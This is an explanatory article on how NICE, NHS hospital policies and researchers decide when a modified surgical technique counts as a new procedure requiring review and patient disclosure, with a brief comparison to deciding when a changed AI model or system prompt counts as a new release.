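# When does a modified surgical technique count as a new procedure, and when does a changed AI model count as a new release?

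## Why does it matter whether an operation counts as new?

Surgeons change the operations they perform all the time, and most of those changes go through no review. In the UK, a hospital has to approve a procedure in advance only if it is "new" or if fresh information has cast doubt on an established one. The same condition governs assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that issues guidance on treatments to the National Health Service (NHS). Newness is therefore a trigger, meaning a condition in a rule that makes review compulsory once it is met. The rules apply to interventional procedures, which NICE defines in *About interventional procedures guidance* as those that involve a cut, a puncture or entry into a body cavity, or that use energy such as radiation or sound. Bowel operations and laser eye treatment both qualify.

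Whether an operation counts as new can affect who has to be told about it. Suppose a surgeon who has always removed diseased bowel through one long cut switches to keyhole surgery, using several small cuts, a camera and long instruments. The organ, the diagnosis and the purpose stay the same. According to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019), the smaller incisions brought less trauma, less pain and quicker recovery, but surgeons gave up seeing and handling the organs directly. If the surgeon regards this as the same operation by another route, possibly nobody has to be told. If it is a new procedure, the hospital and the patient have to be told, and probably NICE as well. Once a procedure is well established, as keyhole surgery now is, NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual* (2016) asks clinicians not to notify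 NICE merely because they are doing it for the first time. A hospital committee may still want to hear about it if the procedure is new to that hospital.

A new drug leaves much less room for this sort of doubt. A company cannot sell one until a regulator has examined the results of laboratory work and a series of trials in people. Regulators license products, which leave the factory the same each time and can be kept off the market. No agency licenses operations, whose results depend on the surgeon, the team and the hospital. A new operation also tends to begin with one surgeon's wish to do better by one patient, so the decision has historically rested with that surgeon. According to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, there are few regulatory requirements for introducing a new technique. New devices do need certification, so a regulator checks the device when an operation relies on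 a new one, but an operation that uses ordinary scalpels and stitches may involve no regulator.

### What the label brings

Under the requirements in NICE's *Interventional Procedures Programme*, dated March 2017, a clinician who plans a new procedure must get the hospital's approval beforehand, even for a procedure meant for emergencies. Hospitals often hand this job to a new procedures committee. Blazeby, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The governance of surgical innovation in the UK National Health Service*, describe these committees as made up mostly of clinicians and managers, usually without patients or specialists in research methods. There is one exemption. A clinician who uses the procedure solely within a study that a research ethics committee has approved does not need the hospital's separate permission. (A research ethics committee is the independent body that must approve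 research on patients; Americans call it an institutional review board.)

The hospital's medical director should also make sure NICE is told about the procedure. NICE issues guidance on about 30 procedures a year. It may recommend "standard arrangements", meaning ordinary practice, or "special arrangements". The University of Bristol's *Landmark study shows consistent approaches to surgical innovation are urgently needed* (2022) explains special arrangements as enhanced patient consent and close monitoring of outcomes. NICE may also restrict the procedure to formal research or advise against using it.

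While NICE is still working on its guidance, the 2017 requirements allow the hospital to approve the procedure only if the clinician has suitable training and experience, the plans for recording and reviewing outcomes are sound, and patients know of the procedure's "special status" and understand that its safety and efficacy are uncertain. By 2026, NICE was asking for more restraint where it had no guidance at all. Until NICE has considered such a procedure, clinicians should use it only in research or, exceptionally, for individually named patients.

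The Royal College of Surgeons of England also calls for a mentor, who watches a defined number of the surgeon's first cases and has the hospital's authority to step in. This is because of the learning curve, the period of raised risk while a surgeon or team is gaining competence. The College points out that surgeons may not realise how steep the curve was until they are past it. It also treats failure to follow the hospital's approval rules as a lack of probity, which is a matter for disciplinary action.

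None of this applies to a minor modification, a change judged too small to require review. A lot therefore depends on a yes-or-no question for which, as the College concedes, there is no agreed test.

### What patients hear

For the patient, the label matters mainly because it can change the decision. In a survey cited by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, around 80% of patients said of three techniques that they could not decide on surgery without knowing whether it would be the surgeon's first time. Since the Montgomery ruling of 2015, English law has also required surgeons to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, not just what other doctors would have told them.

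When an operation counts as new, many hospitals in England and Wales instruct clinicians to tell the patient so. Ochieng, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative documentary analysis of guidance on information provision and consent*, asked every acute hospital trust in England and every health board in Wales for its policy on new procedures, and reviewed 113. Twenty-two gave no guidance on what to tell patients: seven did not mention consent, and fifteen did little more than require it. In 73 of the other 91, hospitals instructed clinicians to tell patients that the procedure was new or had "special status". That is 80% of the policies with guidance on what to tell patients, and about 65% of all 113.

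Even the agreement between policies is weaker than it looks. Many hospitals had copied their wording from a 2003 Department of Health circular, including the phrase "special status", which a patient might well not take to mean "we have not done many of these". Only one policy required clinicians to distinguish a procedure new to the hospital from one new to everybody. Three addressed how long a procedure stays new, and one of those set the limit at the first five patients. Of the 91 policies, 67 mentioned written information for patients in some form, but only 30 made it compulsory.

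All of these instructions depend on somebody first deciding that the procedure is new. Zahra, Paramasivan and colleagues (2020), in *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, interviewed 26 surgeons and 16 people involved in regulating new procedures. Everyone agreed that patients should get extra information if a procedure was innovative, but it was hard to decide which procedures were. One thoracic surgeon called an operation his team had designed new, but said he did not tell patients how it differed from the standard one because the difference was too technical and the team viewed it as "just a variation". An orthopaedic surgeon used a technique that he estimated no more than nine or ten surgeons in the country performed, but he needed no approval because it was classed under the name of a broader procedure. Zahra and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of defining innovation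 affected whether patients heard about the novel parts of their surgery and which review process, if any, the procedure went through.

Those are surgeons' accounts of their own habits. For *What Are Patients Told About Innovative Surgical Procedures?*, Elliott, Ochieng and colleagues (2022) recorded 37 consultations about seven procedures, including robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus. The clinicians had all said beforehand that patients should know the procedure was new. In 10 of the consultations, they explicitly told the patient it was new. In 19 they presented it as advanced or as the future, and in 6 they described it as the same as the established treatment. The table compares these counts with the hospital policies, but only roughly, because the two studies did not match hospitals to consultations.

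| What the patient should hear | Policies requiring it, of 91 (Ochieng and colleagues) | Consultations that included it, of 37 (Elliott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure is new | 73 (80%) | 10 (27%) |
| The clinician's experience with it (in the consultations: that it is limited) | 57 (63%) | 6 (16%) |
| Uncertainty about outcomes (in the policies: uncertainty, or risks and benefits) | 58 (64%) | 13 (35%) |
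| The state of the evidence (in the consultations: that it is limited) | 3 (3%) | 7 (19%) |

All 37 consultations covered potential benefits, and no patient declined the procedure. In later interviews, many patients believed it was more established than it was. The sample is small, and the clinicians had volunteered and knew they were being recorded, which if anything should have made them more forthcoming than usual. They had already identified their procedures as innovative, and hospital committees had approved five of the seven (one only after the team had been using it for a while). Recognising that a procedure is new seems necessary for telling patients so, but it is not enough to ensure that clinicians tell them.

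### Variation, innovation and research

Surgeons and regulators distinguish between routine variation, research and innovation. Routine variation is the adjustment any surgeon makes to suit the patient, such as a slightly longer cut to improve access. Research is an organised attempt to find something out, and innovation lies somewhere between the two. The Royal College of Surgeons of England takes its definition of innovation ("new techniques, modified strategies, or innovative instruments") from the IDEAL framework, a scheme for evaluating surgical innovation in stages, but acknowledges that it remains unclear how and when a variation becomes an innovation. It treats an old procedure that is new to a hospital or surgeon as a matter of introduction rather than innovation, though such a procedure may need just as much support.

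*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission produced in 1979 for what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is the classic text on the boundary between innovation and research. It separates research from practice by purpose. Practice aims solely at the well-being of an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research aims to test a hypothesis and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge". When a clinician "departs in a significant way from standard or accepted practice", the commission wrote, the innovation "does not, in and of itself, constitute research", even if the procedure is untested. The commission did recommend that "radically new procedures" become the object of formal research at an early stage, and it made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this for a "major innovation".

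That passage sets two thresholds, a significant departure and a radically new procedure, but the commission didn't say how to measure either. A wide range of surgery falls between them, and nobody has to study it even though it differs from accepted practice. Because the distinction also relies on purpose, a surgeon who writes a protocol to find out whether a changed operation works needs ethics approval, under the commission's general rule that any element of research calls for review. A surgeon who makes the same change because it seems better for the patient doesn't need approval, although the patient runs the same risk and nobody learns as much. Beauchamp and Saghai, in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a segregation model because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive, and they say it was still the standard in US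 federal regulations when they wrote.

### Two ways to get it wrong

If the definition of a new operation is too broad, committees end up reviewing trivial changes. Surgeons combine and adapt techniques constantly, so reviewing every adjustment would use up clinicians' time, delay improvements and perhaps teach surgeons to stop seeking review. If the definition is too narrow, committees miss changes that matter, patients consent to a different operation from the one they think they are getting, and nobody collects the results that would expose a problem. The Royal College of Surgeons of England gives the example of a breast surgeon who devised a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" alone, outside peer review, and harmed large numbers of patients.

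The second error is much harder to see. A needless review produces forms and minutes and irritates the surgeon, but a change that nobody labelled as new has no separate record, and its results are counted with those of the standard operation. We should therefore be wary of any impression that committees mostly err by being too fussy.

Blazeby and colleagues found some evidence of both errors when they followed the committees of five English hospitals for a year. The committees considered 22 procedures that had no national guidance, and NICE heard about two of them. It judged both to be modifications of procedures with a known safety profile, suitable for standard care. Three hospitals approved robot-assisted operations as standard care, citing NICE's guidance on keyhole surgery. In effect, they reasoned that an operation is still keyhole surgery when a robot holds the instruments. NICE still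 treated the question as open in 2025, when it approved five robotic technologies for use while clinicians collect and share outcome data. The study's sample was small, and the hospitals knew that researchers were observing them.

### The same question about AI

AI developers face a similar decision whenever they change a system that people already use. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust by training it on data. A model update is a changed version that the developer offers in place of an earlier one, often under the same name. A fine-tune is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, and a company other than the original developer may do it.

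A system's behavior can also change while the model stays the same. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes. The deployment setting is the combination of users, tools, permissions and safeguards the model is used with. The same model might answer homework questions on a website and, with access to a company's files and permission to run commands, also operate that company's software. The nearest surgical equivalent is a familiar operation applied to a new indication, meaning a different condition or group of patients.

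As in surgery, whether a release is called "new" helps determine what testing and disclosure follow. A developer that announces a new model may test it for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. It may do less of both for an update under the old name, and users may not learn that anything has changed. As with surgical techniques, too few changes can be treated as new, or too many. Fully retesting a system after every edit to its prompt would be as unworkable as holding a committee hearing on every small change to an operation. Unlike a surgeon's altered technique, which reaches one patient at a time, a model update can reach every user on the day it is released.

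## What do NICE and hospital policies count as a new procedure?

To decide whether a procedure is new, NICE asks whether anyone yet knows how well it works and how safe it is, while most hospitals ask whether they or the surgeon have done it before. A procedure can easily be new by one of these definitions and not by the other. An operation that a surgeon has performed for years and then alters may not clearly fit either definition.

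### NICE's definition

Anyone may notify NICE about a procedure, but most notifications come from clinicians. *Notifications about interventional procedures*, a chapter of NICE's current manual, gives two grounds for notification. The first is that the procedure is "novel, with an unknown or uncertain efficacy and/or safety profile". The second is that an established procedure has been changed and the changed version "may have" different efficacy or safety from the original. Efficacy means producing the desired result under research conditions.

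Both grounds concern a procedure's results as well as its novelty. A procedure that nobody has performed before qualifies because its results are uncertain, and a variation qualifies only if it may change the results. That is a low bar, since almost any change to an operation could affect its results slightly. NICE narrows the rule by saying that minor alterations do not merit notification, and gives as its example "a small change in the length or site of an incision to improve access". This is its only example, and it is an easy one, because hardly anybody would call a slightly longer cut a new operation. It gives little help to a surgeon who has started closing the bowel in a different way.

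Another weakness of the ground for variations is that the surgeon has to predict whether a change might affect results, which is what an evaluation is supposed to find out. A surgeon who feels sure that a change is harmless will conclude that there is nothing to notify, and may be wrong. The rule does, however, specify the baseline against which a change is compared, which is the established procedure rather than the surgeon's own recent practice.

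NICE does not want to be notified when a clinician first uses a well-established procedure, presumably because the uncertainty then lies in the clinician's skill, which national guidance can do little about.

NICE does not assess every procedure it is notified of. Under a remit set by the Department of Health in 2003, it takes on procedures that are not yet "generally considered established clinical practice", and established procedures if new information raises doubts about their efficacy or safety. The procedure must already be available in the NHS or the private sector, or be about to be used there for the first time outside formal research. If it involves a device, at least one such device must have regulatory approval for that use. NICE excludes standard practice with a "sufficiently well-known" record.

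NICE sets no number of surgeons or patients at which a procedure becomes established, so its staff have to use judgement. They ask experts how novel the procedure is, whether anyone in the UK uses it and whether guidance would help. If doubt remains, an associate director decides. NICE publishes a list on its website of the procedures it turns away, with its reasons, so a surgeon with a borderline case could at least look for a precedent.

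The newest operations may get no guidance for a time. If a procedure seems to fall within NICE's remit but there is no evidence to assess, NICE lists it and monitors it until there is some. This is reasonable for a body that works by reviewing evidence, but it means NICE has least to offer a surgeon who is about to perform a procedure for the first time anywhere.

Before deciding whether a procedure is new, NICE has to decide which procedure it is. Interventional procedures have no universally recognised set of names, and NICE sometimes renames a procedure that a clinician has notified. It removes brand names because its guidance covers procedures, not particular devices. Switching to another manufacturer's device may therefore still count as the same procedure. NICE may also split a notification that covers two distinct indications, for example when safety or efficacy is likely to differ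 between them, so a familiar operation on a new group of patients can get its own assessment. The case of the orthopaedic surgeon with the rarely used technique showed that names matter just as much inside hospitals.

### The missing sentence about robots

NICE used to generally exclude robotic surgery from its remit. An earlier edition of the same chapter, NICE's *Notifications to the programme*, described robotic procedures as generally "a minor modification of their non-robotic equivalent", to be assessed only if "the procedure differs substantially because of the robotic element". A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* mentions NICE guidance on robot-assisted kidney transplants and on a robot-assisted heart bypass done entirely by keyhole surgery. Both presumably came under the exception.

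The sentence about robots is missing from the edition of 27 November 2025. NICE most likely removed it in July or October 2025, when, according to NICE's *Update information*, it revised the manual to align it with a new manual for health technology. The edition that contained the sentence dates from before July, when NICE removed an earlier chapter and renumbered this one. November's change only removed Scotland from the nations that the guidance covers.

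NICE doesn't seem to have announced or explained the deletion. It is not in *Proposed changes to existing programme manuals and interim documents* (2025), which NICE put out for consultation in February. Nor is it in a second list with the same title from August, although that list covers the notifications chapter and includes changes as small as replacing "specialist advisers" with "experts" throughout. The February consultation drew 650 comments from 37 organisations and individuals, and NICE did not mention robots in its published responses. In *HealthTech Manual post consultation* (2025), a paper for its May board meeting, NICE asked for approval of "minor updates" to the procedures manual, and the deletion may have been one of them.

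One plausible explanation is that NICE saw less reason to keep a blanket statement about the operations once it had begun evaluating the robots themselves, though the only evidence for this is the timing. In April 2025 it published *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures*, which assesses the robots as technologies. Digital Health's *NICE approves 11 robotic surgery systems for use in the NHS* (2025) reported on this together with approvals of other robotic systems.

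Since NICE removed the sentence, robotic operations have fallen under the general test of whether using the robot may change efficacy or safety. They are not automatically new, but a hospital that wants to treat one as the old operation can no longer cite a line in NICE's manual that says so. The three hospitals that Blazeby and colleagues saw approving robotic operations under guidance on keyhole surgery reasoned much as NICE had in the earlier edition.

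### What hospitals count as new

Each hospital organisation writes its own definition. Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*, collected these definitions for INTRODUCE, a study of how new procedures and devices enter the NHS. Between November 2017 and November 2018 they approached all 150 acute trusts in England, which run the hospitals, and seven health boards in Wales. Of these 157 organisations, twenty said they had no policy and nine did not reply. The researchers found 113 policies that met their criteria, the same number that Ochieng and colleagues reviewed for guidance on consent.

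One researcher read all the policies and copied out every passage about when a procedure needed approval and from whom. Because the wording varied so much, second readers independently repeated this for a fifth of the policies instead of the planned tenth. Three of the researchers then sorted the passages into themes.

Of the 113 policies, 109 included some guidance on when a procedure should go to the hospital's own committee, and 34 on when it should go to a research ethics committee. The table lists the main triggers, and a single policy could include several.

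| Trigger | Policies requiring the hospital's approval, of 109 | Policies recommending research ethics approval, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| First use in the organisation | 69 (63%) | 1 (only if the technique is not established) |
| First use by the clinician | 67 (61%) | 0 |
| Major modification | 42 (39%) | 0 |
| Uncertain or changed outcomes | 28 (26%) | 5 |
| Extra training needed | 26 (24%) | 2 |
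| New indication | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| First use anywhere | 6 (6%) | 7 |
| New part of the body | 5 (5%) | 0 |

The two most common triggers depend on who is operating and where, and only indirectly on the procedure itself. Under the rule about clinicians, a surgeon may need approval to start doing an operation that a colleague does every week. One hospital applied this rule only to "a doctor no longer in a training post", presumably because trainees work under supervision. Five policies limited the rule to established procedures, and three limited it to those that were also new to the organisation.

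Changes to the operation itself get much less attention. Only 42 policies mentioned major modifications, and only nine of these gave examples of what counted as major. Under the other 33, surgeons had to seek approval for major modifications but work out for themselves what those were. This trigger matters most for deciding when a modified technique becomes a new procedure, yet most hospitals either left it out of their policies or didn't define it.

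Some hospital policies are more precise. One hospital specified that switching an operation from open to endoscopic surgery counted as new and needed a proposal. Under that rule, keyhole bowel surgery would count as a new procedure. Five hospitals asked whether a procedure would be used in a different part of the body, and three asked whether it would be combined with other treatments. A surgeon can answer both questions without deciding whether a change is "major".

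About a third of the 109 policies had no separate trigger for changes to the procedure. Suppose a surgeon at one of these hospitals substantially alters an operation that they and the hospital have done for years. If the policy has no trigger for outcomes or training either, the surgeon has to go to the committee only if somebody decides that the altered version is a different procedure, and so a first use. The surgeon who made the change will often be the person best placed to decide that.

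Small differences in wording can also change who has to report. One hospital used nearly the same two grounds as NICE, but required approval for a variation that "is likely to have" a different efficacy or safety profile, where NICE now says "may have". A surgeon who thinks a change is probably harmless ought to report it under NICE's wording but need not under the hospital's.

In ten policies, cost determined whether a change needed approval. One hospital required approval for any change with financial consequences, whether "minor or major in clinical terms". Hospitals have good reasons to control spending, but cost is a poor guide to which operations are new. Under this hospital's rule, a harmless change that used an expensive device would go to the committee, while a risky one that used ordinary stitches might not.

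Hospitals also disagreed about what their committees were for. Thirty-six policies required evidence, and one hospital said its policy covered techniques that "will form an accepted part of normal clinical practice". A committee with that job introduces procedures already proven elsewhere. Yet 28 policies gave the committee procedures whose outcomes were uncertain or had changed. One hospital's committee might therefore exist to supervise the kind of unproven operation that another's would have to turn away. No hospital defined "uncertain" outcomes, and those that limited the committee to "established" procedures did not define "established".

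Fifty of the policies had passed their review dates by the time Cousins and colleagues received them. The planned interval between reviews averaged 33 months, with a maximum of 134. Some hospitals may have improved their wording since, although the researchers thought this unlikely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Written policies also reveal little about how hospitals behave. *The introduction of new interventional procedures in the British National Health Service* (Lourenco, Grant and colleagues, 2010) drew on interviews with 14 people from organisations that provided or paid for care, and found that arrangements for introducing procedures ranged from very structured to almost non-existent. The interviewees said that costs, training needs, support from colleagues and pressure from the public or policy-makers influenced whether a procedure was adopted.

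The second part of INTRODUCE deals with practice. The University of Bristol's *Examining the oversight of surgical innovation* describes work with five NHS trusts to learn how the committees reach decisions. Blazeby and colleagues appear to have done this work when they followed committees at five English hospitals for a year.

### When a new procedure counts as research

Whether a procedure goes to the hospital's committee or to a research ethics committee affects patients. Cousins and colleagues point out that in research, patients must receive written information and a choice about whether to have the treatment. Researchers must report adverse events, and a named sponsor is responsible for the study. The standards are less clear when a hospital approves a procedure by itself.

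Only 34 of the 113 policies gave guidance on when to seek research ethics approval. The most common reason for seeking it, given in 15 policies, was that NICE had already restricted the procedure to research, while three others cited a lack of national guidance. Six policies referred to "insufficient" evidence, but only two hospitals suggested what would be insufficient, such as the absence of any peer-reviewed report of the procedure's use elsewhere. Four policies used terms such as "original", "completely new" or "experimental" without defining them. One hospital considered innovative treatment to be research only if it included gene therapy, which would exempt nearly all surgery.

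Some policies also directly contradicted each other. Uncertain or changed outcomes were a reason for local approval in 28 policies and for research ethics approval in five, and two hospitals included both instructions in the same policy. A need for extra training was a reason for local approval in 26 policies and for research ethics approval in two.

The most troubling conflict is over operations that nobody has ever done. Six hospitals' policies let their own committees approve these, and seven required research ethics approval. About a hundred other policies had no explicit rule. Because a first use anywhere is also a first use in the organisation, many of those hospitals would probably send the operation to their own committee by default. One hospital could therefore handle an untested operation as an ordinary local approval while a nearby hospital handles the same operation as a research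 project.

The Health Research Authority, the UK body that hospitals and researchers consult on whether a project needs ethics review, treats a change from accepted standards of care as a feature of research, but it does not specify how large the change must be or what kind. It otherwise identifies research mainly by methods such as randomisation. Surgeons who change an operation without setting up a study therefore get about as little guidance from it as they did from the Belmont commission.

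Published work is similarly inconsistent. Cousins and colleagues cite reviews of three innovations: a keyhole operation on the liver through the chest, a magnetic device for acid reflux and a combined technique for removing polyps from the colon. Between 25% and 67% of the observational studies in these reviews reported research ethics approval. Some surgeons may have obtained approval without mentioning it, and the figures exclude surgeons who did not publish their results.

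Two patient representatives who commented on the findings were surprised by how much the policies varied and wanted a standard approach. They also worried that if surgeons had to apply to research ethics committees more often, they might avoid the process altogether.

### New to the world and new here

Under NICE's test, a procedure can count as new even after many surgeons have performed it, as long as it is not established and its results are uncertain. People sometimes describe this test as "new to the world", which is a little too strong, and the hospitals' tests as "new here". The contrast is still useful because the two ideas apply to different changes, as the simple cases in the table show.

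| Case | Within NICE's definition? | First use in the hospital? | First use by the surgeon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon devises an operation that nobody has done | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital starts offering an operation that is standard elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes, unless the surgeon learned it elsewhere |
| A surgeon takes up an operation that colleagues in the same hospital do routinely | No | No | Yes |
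| An experienced team changes a standard operation in a way that may affect complications | Yes | Only if someone calls it a different procedure | Only if someone calls it a different procedure |
| New evidence casts doubt on an operation that the hospital has offered for years | Yes | No | No |
| A surgeon makes a slightly longer cut to improve access | No | No | No |

Under NICE's definition, an operation stops being new for every hospital, including those that have never tried it, once surgeons have published enough good evidence about it. But a hospital's first team still has to go through its own learning curve, and may need equipment and aftercare that the hospital has never provided. An operation being new to a hospital is therefore a sensible reason to require training and supervision, although the committee can infer very little from it about whether the operation works.

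Both NICE and hospital policies can miss a change that an experienced team makes to its own standard operation. Hospital rules based on first use may not apply, because neither the hospital nor the surgeon appears to be doing anything for the first time. NICE's definition covers the change if it may affect efficacy or safety, but NICE has to hear about it from the team, who may think it too small to mention.

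The five-hospital study by Blazeby and colleagues suggests that NICE often does not hear about procedures that hospital committees have taken up. In the only two cases that reached NICE, it did not think the procedure new enough to need special treatment. Two cases are too few to estimate how often committees and NICE disagree, but they show that it happens.

A surgeon can truthfully call an operation "new" when it is new only to that hospital, or when nobody knows its long-term results. Patients can't easily tell which the surgeon means, though they might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. Ochieng and colleagues found that only one hospital's policy required clinicians to explain which they meant.

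According to Cousins and colleagues, publications from Australia and Canada similarly recommend review by the hospital when a procedure has "significantly changed" or when the organisation has not done it before. "Significantly" excludes minor changes, much as "major" does in the English and Welsh policies. One American paper recommends local review if nobody has yet used the procedure on a large scale. Cousins and colleagues found that none of these publications made clear what counted as new or when an innovation should take place within a research study.

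Some overseas proposals include oversight that most NHS policies lack. An Australian paper and an American one recommend introducing an innovative procedure in stages under the local committee's supervision, rather than approving it in a single decision. Another American paper recommends sending procedures to an institutional review board if they are high-risk, have no outcome data or have never been used in humans.

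## Can surgeons tell when they are doing something new?

Most rules on new procedures, including hospital triggers and NICE's notification system, take effect only after a surgeon recognises that an operation is new and tells somebody. North American surgeons largely regulate their own innovations unless these involve a drug or device, according to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, a review of surgical innovations.

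To test whether surgeons can tell when something is new, researchers have mainly asked them about it. The answers can show whether surgeons agree with one another, but not whether a surgeon would notice during an ordinary operation that a change was new.

### What surgeons say about innovation

The larger of the two main studies is a survey of US surgeons that Reitsma and Moreno published in 2005. They analysed 665 responses to a 46-item questionnaire. They asked surgeons how innovative surgery differed from research and from ordinary practice, what they knew of the federal rules on research, and whether innovations needed specific consent and review by an institutional review board. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the book that grew out of the survey, US surgeons perform many modified operations, perhaps most, as therapy and without a board's prior approval.

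The surgeons were fairly cautious about the hypothetical innovations in the questionnaire. Reitsma and Moreno concluded that there were recognisable criteria for extra scrutiny. Some innovations clearly fell under the rules for research, while others did not quite fit but might still need oversight. *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation* (Birchley, Ives and colleagues, 2019) instead cites the survey as evidence that surgeons have little consensus about what innovation is. Both readings could be right, because a surgeon may be careful about an example that a researcher has picked out and still disagree with colleagues about which of their own changes belong in the same category. The respondents tended to regard routine variation as normal surgery rather than research, but that distinction only helps once somebody has decided that a change is routine.

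In an earlier pilot, Reitsma and Moreno asked about real operations. They chose 59 articles on innovative surgery, published between 1992 and 2000, and sent the authors an anonymous questionnaire. Twenty-one replied. Fourteen confirmed that their work was research, but only six of the 21 had gone to a review board beforehand, so at least eight had done what they called research without prior review. Only seven had mentioned in the consent form that the procedure was innovative. The sample is very small, and surgeons with something to hide may not have replied. Still, the respondents had recognised the novelty of their work well enough to publish it, and most hadn't sought review beforehand.

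In *Identifying surgical innovation*, Rogers, Lotz and colleagues (2014) asked 18 Australian surgeons for examples of innovation and how innovation, variation and research differ. The surgeons had no uniform view, but between them they named five features that distinguish innovation from variation: newness, degree of change, risk, impact, and a need for formal processes. They did not agree on how innovation differs from research.

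Some of these features would be little use to a surgeon planning an operation. Nobody knows an operation's impact before doing it, and the risk is often uncertain too. The need for formal processes is a circular test, because the surgeon is trying to find out whether a formal process is needed. Newness and the degree of change are easier to judge in advance, but neither has an obvious cut-off. Eighteen interviews are too few to estimate how common each view is, but enough to show that experienced surgeons disagree. The UK surgeons whom Zahra and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble, yet some NHS trusts rely heavily on surgeons to decide what to tell patients about an innovation.

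London (2006), in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, considers whether such differences reflect a profession that prizes independence and individual initiative. He thinks this may be part of the explanation but should not obscure a deeper conceptual problem. Judging by his subtitle, "Individuating and Assessing Surgical Procedures", that problem is deciding when two operations count as different procedures, which is also the problem NICE has with names.

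### Four definitions and one change

Published definitions of innovation also conflict, though a good one might settle these disagreements. Birchley and colleagues set out to write a workable definition and analysed 72 sources from surgery, ethics, economics and other fields. They collected six definitions and ended by proposing that regulators drop the word "innovation".

Suppose a surgeon devises a different pattern of stitches for joining two ends of bowel. The pattern requires no new equipment, and she will use it in the same kinds of patients as before. Nobody has reported results for it. She expects fewer leaks, but there could be more. The table applies four of the six definitions to her change. One comes from the IDEAL framework, one from an article by Meyerson, one from Reitsma and Moreno, and one from Hughes-Hallett and colleagues.

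| Definition | What innovation requires | Is the new stitch pattern an innovation? |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL framework | A new or modified procedure that differs from local practice, has undescribed outcomes and may carry risk | Yes |
| Meyerson | A departure from standard practice that is both "nonvalidated and major" | No, if changing the stitches is not "major" |
| Reitsma and Moreno | Among other possibilities, a "significant modification of a standard technique" | It depends on what "significant" means |
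| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | A process of introducing a technique that "initiates a change in clinical practice" | Perhaps later, if other surgeons take it up |

The answers can also change while the operation stays the same. If the surgeon publishes the results of her first ten patients, the stitch pattern arguably stops being an innovation under the IDEAL definition, because its outcomes have been described. Ten patients would provide very little evidence of how often the join leaks, so the pattern would presumably remain unvalidated under Meyerson's definition. That matters only if the change is also major.

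A fifth definition, by Lee, is much broader. A change counts as innovation if it has any one of five features, including a need for new training or the potential for increased cost. Taken literally, this definition would include switching to a more expensive version of a familiar instrument.

Birchley and colleagues explain why it is so hard to give a definition the right breadth. Words such as "major" and "significant" exclude trivial changes, but surgeons can disagree about what each one means. Without them, a definition covers far too much. Critics consider the IDEAL definition too broad and of little practical use, but researchers still use it. *Surgeon views regarding the adoption of a novel surgical innovation*, a systematic review, included only studies of innovations that met it. The shorter IDEAL wording that the Royal College of Surgeons of England prefers is even broader because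 it has no condition about outcomes or risk.

### The Macquarie definition and checklist

Hutchison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia, including Rogers, published another definition in 2015. They drew on the interviews with surgeons and on earlier literature, and warned against using words such as "major" without clear guidance. Their definition instead lists the ways a procedure can be new.

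Under a definition reprinted by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, a procedure is innovative if its technique or device is completely new, new to that part of the body, or new to that group of patients. The first face transplant involved a completely new technique. The first laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery, was a completely new device, and using it in a different body cavity would be new to that part of the body. An operation extended to children, whose results may differ from those of adults, would be new to that group of patients. The body-part criterion does not apply to procedures that surgeons perform all over the body, such as fixing fractures.

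The definition sets no minimum size for a change. Its examples of innovative techniques include a "different incision position or size", but NICE uses a small change to an incision as its example of an alteration too minor to notify. A surgeon who planned to move an incision by two centimetres could therefore get opposite answers from the two documents.

The same group built a checklist on the definition, the Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool, for hospitals to use before an operation. It has two questions, each in several parts:

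- Have this hospital and this surgeon both used all the planned techniques, instruments and devices before?
- Are they routinely used for this indication, and in patients of this age, with this patient's other illnesses and, where it matters, of this sex?

If every answer is "yes", the operation is standard practice or a variation on it. A "no" to the question about previous use may only mean that an established procedure is new to the surgeon or hospital. The hospital should then find out what experience others have had with it, and decide what training and supervision the surgeon needs and what to tell patients. If nobody has done the procedure anywhere, it may be an innovation.

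If a technique is not routinely used, that also suggests innovation, even if the surgeon knows the technique well. The hospital should then ask whether the surgeon knows the likely outcomes, whether the results would interest other surgeons enough to be publishable, and whether the team needs special preparation.

The checklist covers introduction, even though the definition of innovation does not. Blakely, Selwood and colleagues (2016), in *Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)*, explain that they wanted to catch every case in which novelty might affect a patient's safety. The definition also includes the part of the body, but the reprinted checklist has no question about it. Using a familiar technique at an unfamiliar site will often still produce a "no" on the checklist because the condition is different too, but this won't always happen.

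The surgeon with the new stitch pattern answers "no" to both parts of the question about previous use, because neither she nor her hospital has used it. The hospital then asks whether anyone has tried it elsewhere. Nobody has, so the stitch pattern is an innovation rather than an introduction, and the hospital can decide on supervision and what to tell patients.

But she could just as honestly reason that the technique is stitching bowel by hand, which she has done hundreds of times. She would then answer "yes" to every question, and nobody would look into the change further. The checklist doesn't specify how finely a surgeon should divide an operation into techniques, and the result for a change like this one depends on how she divides it.

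By the time the surgeon operates on the second patient, she and the hospital have already used the pattern once, so the answer to the question about previous use is no longer "no". Whether the hospital reviews the operation again depends on whether she thinks one use makes the pattern "routinely" used for that condition. Schwartz, whom Birchley and colleagues discuss, would instead exempt a single instance of innovation and review repeated ones.

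A decision tree from the Royal College of Surgeons of England might reduce these problems. It refers surgeons with a new idea to the Macquarie tool to decide whether it is a variation or an innovation, but it also advises them to discuss a proposed variation with the surgical team and the clinical or medical director. If surgeons always did this, mislabelling an idea would matter less, though they would still have to notice that they were proposing a variation.

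### A pilot without published results

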